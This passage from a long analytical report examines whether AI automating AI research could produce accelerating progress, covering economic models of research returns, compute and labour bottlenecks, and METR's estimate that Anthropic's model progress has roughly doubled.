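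The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60 percent figure comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The calculation also depends on how far extra work on some research tasks can make up for too little work on others. No one has measured this, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the whole economy. If extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, r for capability would fall to about 1.3.

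Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only efficiency too low | 37% |
| Only capability too low | 7% |
| Both too low | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. If this is right, forecasters who track AI's progress on longer and harder tasks are following the part of the loop that is less likely to fail.

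The model may also underestimate some kinds of progress. It would treat AI that chose research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task, although some forecasters expect this ability to drive the acceleration. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which could lead it to overestimate progress.

### How much a better model adds to research

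Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research. They ask how much more research gets done when a slightly better AI model replaces the previous one. They measure the model's improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point on this index.

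They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Judging by past models, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of effort produces about one doubling of efficiency.
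3. The loop therefore needs those 4.5 points to double research effort, which requires about 15 percent per point.

In practice, each point seems to have made engineers about 9 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. The 9 percent figure assumes that this fourfold gain compounded evenly over the 16 points. At that rate, 4.5 points add a little under 50 percent to research effort, about half of what the loop needs.

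Even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and research speeds up less than the engineers do, because labour is only one of its inputs. But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

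People draw very different conclusions from this model. Chan and colleagues cite it when they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. The technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

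The gap between 1.7 and 5 to 10 comes largely from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers now. If the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger, each point must add only 1.5 to 3 percent to researchers' productivity, so the full 16 points made them about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive rather than four times. This pessimistic reading is plausible for the present, since technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. It is weaker as a forecast because the gain per point could rise quickly as AI takes over more of the work.

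The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, which covers every stage of AI development, is tenfold. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort may be producing less than one doubling of efficiency, which would put the threshold above 15 percent.

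### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different stages of automation. Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen once AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop can sustain itself. Better AI adds less to research when people still do much of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now and still accelerate after full automation.

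The remaining disagreement comes largely from how researchers measure inputs and outputs, and the choice of input alone can change the answer. Tadepalli obtains an r of 1.07 by comparing efficiency gains with staff growth at leading AI companies. Also counting the computing power used for experiments would lower r to 0.8. Using the number of researchers and engineers in the whole sector instead, which has grown by only about 23 percent a year, would raise it to about 4.4. The staff of a few companies is the right measure if most of the important ideas came from them, but it overstates the growth in research effort if those companies borrowed heavily from outside.

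The choice of output matters even more. Three of the four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli combines show improvements of about 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Improvements that worked equally well at any size produced a gain of only about 2.6-fold over the period, or 9 percent a year. On its own, that figure would put r at about 0.1.

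This is the most serious challenge to the optimistic estimates, because a loop driven only by software would run on a fixed amount of hardware, and AI might discover excellent algorithms that need larger computers than anyone has. But 0.1 is probably too low, since today's computers are already large enough to benefit from many algorithms that need large computers, and researchers may not have found all of them.

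Prices don't settle the question either. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. As Tadepalli points out, these figures also reflect better hardware, pricing changes and the extra computing power companies used in training to make their models cheaper to run.

Better data on efficiency would narrow the estimates most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Progress accelerated in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

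AI companies already have much of the necessary information. They know how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. They also know how much computing power they used to train each model, which outsiders have had to estimate since 2024. Past records alone can't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing, but companies could test this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, using AI labour instead of human researchers to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

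## What could stall the loop: computing power, human-only tasks and time

Even a high r might not keep the loop going, because the estimates of r come from years when AI companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time. Full automation would multiply research labour while the number of chips stayed about the same. If research needs both, most of the extra labour could be wasted.

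### When one input runs short

Two inputs are complements when plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A bakery with a single oven gains from a second baker but gains almost nothing from a hundredth. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far one input can replace another, and often put it into this formula:

R = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

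- R is research effort, as in the law of motion.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- a is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = K^a · L^(1−a).

Suppose the weights are equal, computing power stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and research effort rises from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. Raising labour to a million would add almost nothing more. If σ is 1, raising labour to 1,000 increases research effort to the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

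| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the law of motion to work out when a fully automated loop would accelerate on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at the ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows however high r is.

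The weight given to computing power also matters. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give it a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research (r) to a third of their value and puts them below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

Software progress could still accelerate dramatically before reaching a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about σ = 0.45 to σ = 0.87. With equal weights, these imply that unlimited AI labour could make software progress between 2 and 100 times as fast as today. For American manufacturing, σ is about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of 5 or 6 times today's pace.

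Forethought expects AI research to be less constrained than this. In the studies behind the estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, so applying the estimates to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Studies over longer periods find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. AI systems doing research might reorganise a laboratory this way in days or weeks.

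Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because a ceiling below 10 seems implausibly low for a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent staff. This is a judgement about what such a staff could do, and a skeptic can accept the low ceiling. Forethought also considers the differences within its range small in the early stages, but as the table shows, a thousandfold rise in labour yields about three times as much research at the top of the range as at the bottom. Forethought tentatively forecasts a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

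### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the computing power used for research and its rental price.

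Whitfill and Wu's method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so a company trying to keep costs down would have used more of it per employee. A 1 percent fall in the price of computing power relative to wages leads to 2 percent more computing power per employee if σ is 2, but only half a percent more if σ is 0.5. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make computing power and labour strong substitutes, so researchers could make up for scarce chips by designing their experiments better and choosing them more carefully.

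They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

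The answers differ because the two versions use different prices for the same purchases. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing power is the input that matters, they were shifting their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But if the input that matters is full-size experiments, its price can rise even as computing gets cheaper. When the price of computing halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In that case, companies were spending more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

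The split held in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The estimates were 1.49 and −0.77 using only data since 2020, and 2.30 and −0.01 using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. A different way of calculating computing prices lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although the threshold is within the margin of error. Even at 0.89, the ceiling with equal weights would be more than 300 times today's research effort.

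Neither version is clearly right. The baseline rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, which instead fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The other version also has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that one news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

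The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its 2024 R&D computing on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade could distort both. The two estimates are better evidence of how much the choice of model matters than of the true value of σ.

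### Whether small experiments are enough

Whether a loop on fixed hardware can keep accelerating depends heavily on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. A related crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether important algorithmic advances carry over from small models to large ones.

Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic could answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, such as those that use 1 percent of a company's computing power, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. It also points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing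 power over the past ten years. This reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

That record is evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies were also adding researchers. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, as Chan and colleagues note, and further work could improve their methods. If experiments at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment, and research would get a large boost. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

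Small tests can also mislead. A laboratory that tried the transformer only on a small model might have judged it a modest improvement, because its largest gains come in big training runs. Tests at several small sizes might have shown that its advantage was growing. Most past algorithmic gains depended on scale in this way, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect what companies were looking for. Companies that expected bigger computers every year had good reason to develop algorithms suited to bigger computers. With fixed hardware, they might look for different algorithms.

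Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But if σ is below 1, research effort can't outgrow computing power for long, so the loop would eventually move only as fast as computing power grows. That growth is fast, but it depends on money, electricity and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

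### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can be a bottleneck in the same way as computing power. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific research. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, then:

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

When AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.67. If AI could do 90 percent of the work, the maximum speedup would be 10 times, and at 99 percent it would be 100 times.

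Tadepalli's limit at 90 percent is far higher, at about 370, because in that model extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for too little work on the others, which Amdahl's law doesn't allow. A laboratory short of expert judgement, for instance, might compensate by trying many more ideas, if it had the computing power to test them. The last few tasks matter a great deal in both models, since going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit tenfold under Amdahl's law and a further 370-fold in Tadepalli's model.

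In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies the same three factors for any field, from cancer drugs to software: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Greater AI productivity brings a field closer to its limit, but only a larger share of tasks or weaker bottlenecks can raise the limit.

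Further automation could keep human-only tasks from stalling the loop. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which software and hardware research are both automated fast enough to set off an explosion, even though some tasks still need humans. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation longest or how much they will slow progress. Research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, may be one of them.

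### Data without an answer key

Language models learned much of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, new internet text will appear too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI that is already better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by having a model generate its own attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on the ones that succeed. AI research partly fits this pattern, since an AI agent can change a training method and measure whether the resulting model improves. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives an ambiguous result.

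It is unclear how much of past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Some of that progress, such as the gain from filtering poor text out of training data, probably can't be repeated. But they also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the data they have, in which case a data shortage would do less damage. AI could also help design new training environments, a skill developers are only beginning to learn.

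### Steps that take time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought considers training time and fixed computing power the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but thinks it's possible to get around both. Developers can repeatedly improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and they can save time by training more efficiently. If training became ten times as efficient, a model that took three months to train could be trained in about nine days. But a company in a race may prefer to use that gain to train a more capable model for the full three months. Ord's result on the length of each trip around the loop applies here. With a fixed delay, progress can be very fast but can't run away to infinity.

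Time also limits how many researchers can usefully work at once. In the law of motion with λ = 0.6, a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, and there is no upper limit on its speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. Similarly, many computations in AI experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Extra chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't shorten any of them.

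Trammell therefore adds a quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early example. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual conclusions about r still hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it only just supports steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

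AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large but one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

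Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and observing at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Laboratories, factories and supply chains

A software loop can run entirely on computers, but developing new chips, medicines and materials also takes physical work. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. In their example, AI could help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it.

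With an accurate enough simulation of a production line, engineers could test many changes at once instead of stopping the real line for each. Better robots could also rebuild a factory faster than today's workers can. But someone has to develop these tools first, so physical industries would probably speed up later than software, even if they eventually speed up a great deal.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

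The loop only needs AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI could improve at an accelerating rate on research tasks with checkable results while its usefulness in most jobs grew slowly.

Their condition for a broad acceleration adds a term to the sum of the loops' strengths, to account for how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as the algorithms improve. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1 percent improvement in algorithms also makes further improvements 0.3 percent less effective at raising broad capabilities, the total falls to 0.9 and growth in broad capabilities slows.

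A shortage of data could stall the loop in fields where results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to favour software, games, mathematics and related areas, perhaps including computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind. The acceleration might then not show up in economic statistics at all, and people who relied on mathematics and coding tests might greatly overestimate its effects in other fields.

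AI's measured effect on business already lags behind what the technology can do. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI's narrow abilities could explain these answers, but so could slow adoption. Some researchers expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects regardless of what the technology can do.

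A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one. An AI system optimizing only its score on a research benchmark could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use. That would ease the data bottleneck in fields where feedback is slow and expensive.

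## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

No company has automated all of its research, so nobody can observe the full feedback loop yet. In 2026, however, Anthropic let an outside organization, METR, measure the partial loop. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

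### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. These details and the main results appear in a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

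METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is conditional on METR's preferred analysis, and other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic. METR's overall judgment is a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

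The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI explains about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers there described "signs of life".

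Readers can debate the AECI scores, but they have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust because much of the evidence isn't public. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

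Anthropic also stood to benefit financially from evidence that its products were improving quickly, because it was preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was planning to list on the stock market later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever.

But Anthropic also had a reason to keep its estimate below two. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of that document, it put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might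 be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. By November, Anthropic was saying in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Because the incentives conflict, it is hard to say whether the published figure is more likely to be too high or too low.

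### What Anthropic's own figures count

The simplest measure Anthropic publishes of Claude's contribution is the share of code that Claude writes. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, notes that AI already writes almost all new code at Anthropic. That share counts lines whether or not they are useful, and it leaves out the time people spend planning, reviewing and interpreting results. It is also too close to 100% to track further gains.

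The volume of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work combine as labour and computing power do at σ = 1, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

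The answer barely changes for other values of σ. If σ is 0.5, meaning code is a poor substitute for thinking and planning, researchers would move time away from coding. They would then have to write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and the time they saved would still make them 2.75 times as productive. If σ is 2, they would spend most of their day coding, need to write code only five times as fast, and end up 2.9 times as productive.

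The eightfold figure itself is less reliable, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. Correcting for this with a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial lowers the rise to about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain to around twofold. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for visualising the tasks in a project. Kwa estimates a productivity gain of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone. Research as a whole speeds up less, since it also needs computing power. By one formula Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

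Anthropic's other headline figure is the share of its research that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the figure, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was on Epoch AI's scale. At the "AI leads" level, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

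By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated with people on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The jump from 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate how much changed in those six months. Because so much work was at the collaborative level, a modest improvement could have moved many tasks at once to the level where Claude leads. The index also doesn't measure speed. The share would rise if Claude took over a task but did it only as fast as a person, and it would stay the same if Claude made its human collaborators three times as fast without taking the lead. If Claude did the 26 percent instantly but helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.35. Doubling the speed of research would therefore depend heavily on the work that people still lead.

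### How the choice of yardstick changes the pace

AI companies also measure progress by pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss does not reflect anything the model learns in this second stage. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own loss figures a month earlier.

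Some of the figures in Kaplan's article appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
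| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than both. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Capability also rose ten points across the three Claude models while their loss stayed nearly constant.

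The two measures also give different estimates of how much progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses and found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. METR found a twofold acceleration.

Part of the gap may reflect differences between the two companies. Each measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. But in the earlier period, reinforcement learning was also producing large gains that the loss did not reflect, and a low figure for past progress makes any later progress look like a bigger acceleration. AECI includes the gains from reinforcement learning, so it is probably the better guide to what finished models can do, although METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks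 are becoming saturated, meaning that models already get most of the questions right.

Neither measure covers much work that lacks a clear right answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also finds, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI reliably completes far shorter tasks there than benchmark-based projections imply. Work without a clear right answer may have sped up much less than AECI.

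### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates the speed-up at perhaps ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra divides progress into two sources, better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose that algorithms used to add *a* to AI's ability each year and compute added *c*. If the total yearly gain doubles while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must now add 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*a* + *c*. That is three times as much as before if the two sources used to contribute equally, and two and a half times if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty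 about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

Improving algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply research labour by four to nine.

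Finally, faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this and kept progress steady. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the necessary speed-up is around tenfold, but considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible. A tenfold speed-up is as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, rather than having nine extra colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

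Small changes in this calculation's initial inputs make a large difference to the result. The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates of the pace. It attributes 80 percent of each acceleration to AI and assumes that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally. The last column gives experiments a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, which turns the square into a cube.

| Measured pace of progress | Speed-up of algorithms due to AI | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, experiments weighted two thirds |
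| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times the old rate | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 6 | 15 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 16 | 66 |

METR's main estimate gives a sixfold speed-up with equal weights, and accounting for the easy ideas already used up would bring it closer to Cotra's ten. The estimate that includes other developers' models gives less than three. Kwa's formula requires researchers to be only about 3.5 times as productive, even for a full doubling. It gives computing power slightly less weight and makes no separate allowance for training compute or for ideas getting harder to find.

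The calculation also assumes that AECI rises in step with the combined gains from algorithms and compute. If new training methods suited the benchmarks especially well, scores could accelerate with much less extra research labour. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable reading of METR's main estimate, but much less certain than the doubling Cotra derives it from.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

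Cotra notes that the figure of ten is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. However, people have previously been badly wrong about how much AI increases their productivity.

In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source developers work on tasks from their own field and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to Kwa, AI made the developers about 20 percent slower, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 72 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken around 50.

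AI has improved so much since the trial that the results are now useful mainly as evidence about self-reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its data showed, since some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to help. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring the effect of AI.

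The experiment that exposed the problem with self-reports has become difficult to repeat, while the reported gains have grown. Part of the original error came from inexperience with AI tools. Anthropic's staff have little of that problem, but that doesn't make the company's surveys precise. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

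A later survey, in which staff reported being four times as productive, raised similar doubts. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks exactly what staff were asked and how long they spent answering. Someone who finishes four times as many tasks, including many that were not worth doing before, could sincerely report a fourfold gain without having produced four times as much useful research.

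The staff's estimate of 12 therefore only weakly supports Cotra's 10. The trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though it did not show that they always overestimate how much it helps them.

### One doubling or continuing acceleration

Even if METR is exactly right, one doubling of the pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, in which the pace would keep rising without more researchers or chips. Anthropic's computing power is still growing, so its record can't yet show how the feedback loop would behave if that growth stopped.

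If the pace doubled and stayed there, that would still be informative, because AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. But that contribution might be growing only fast enough to keep the pace steady.

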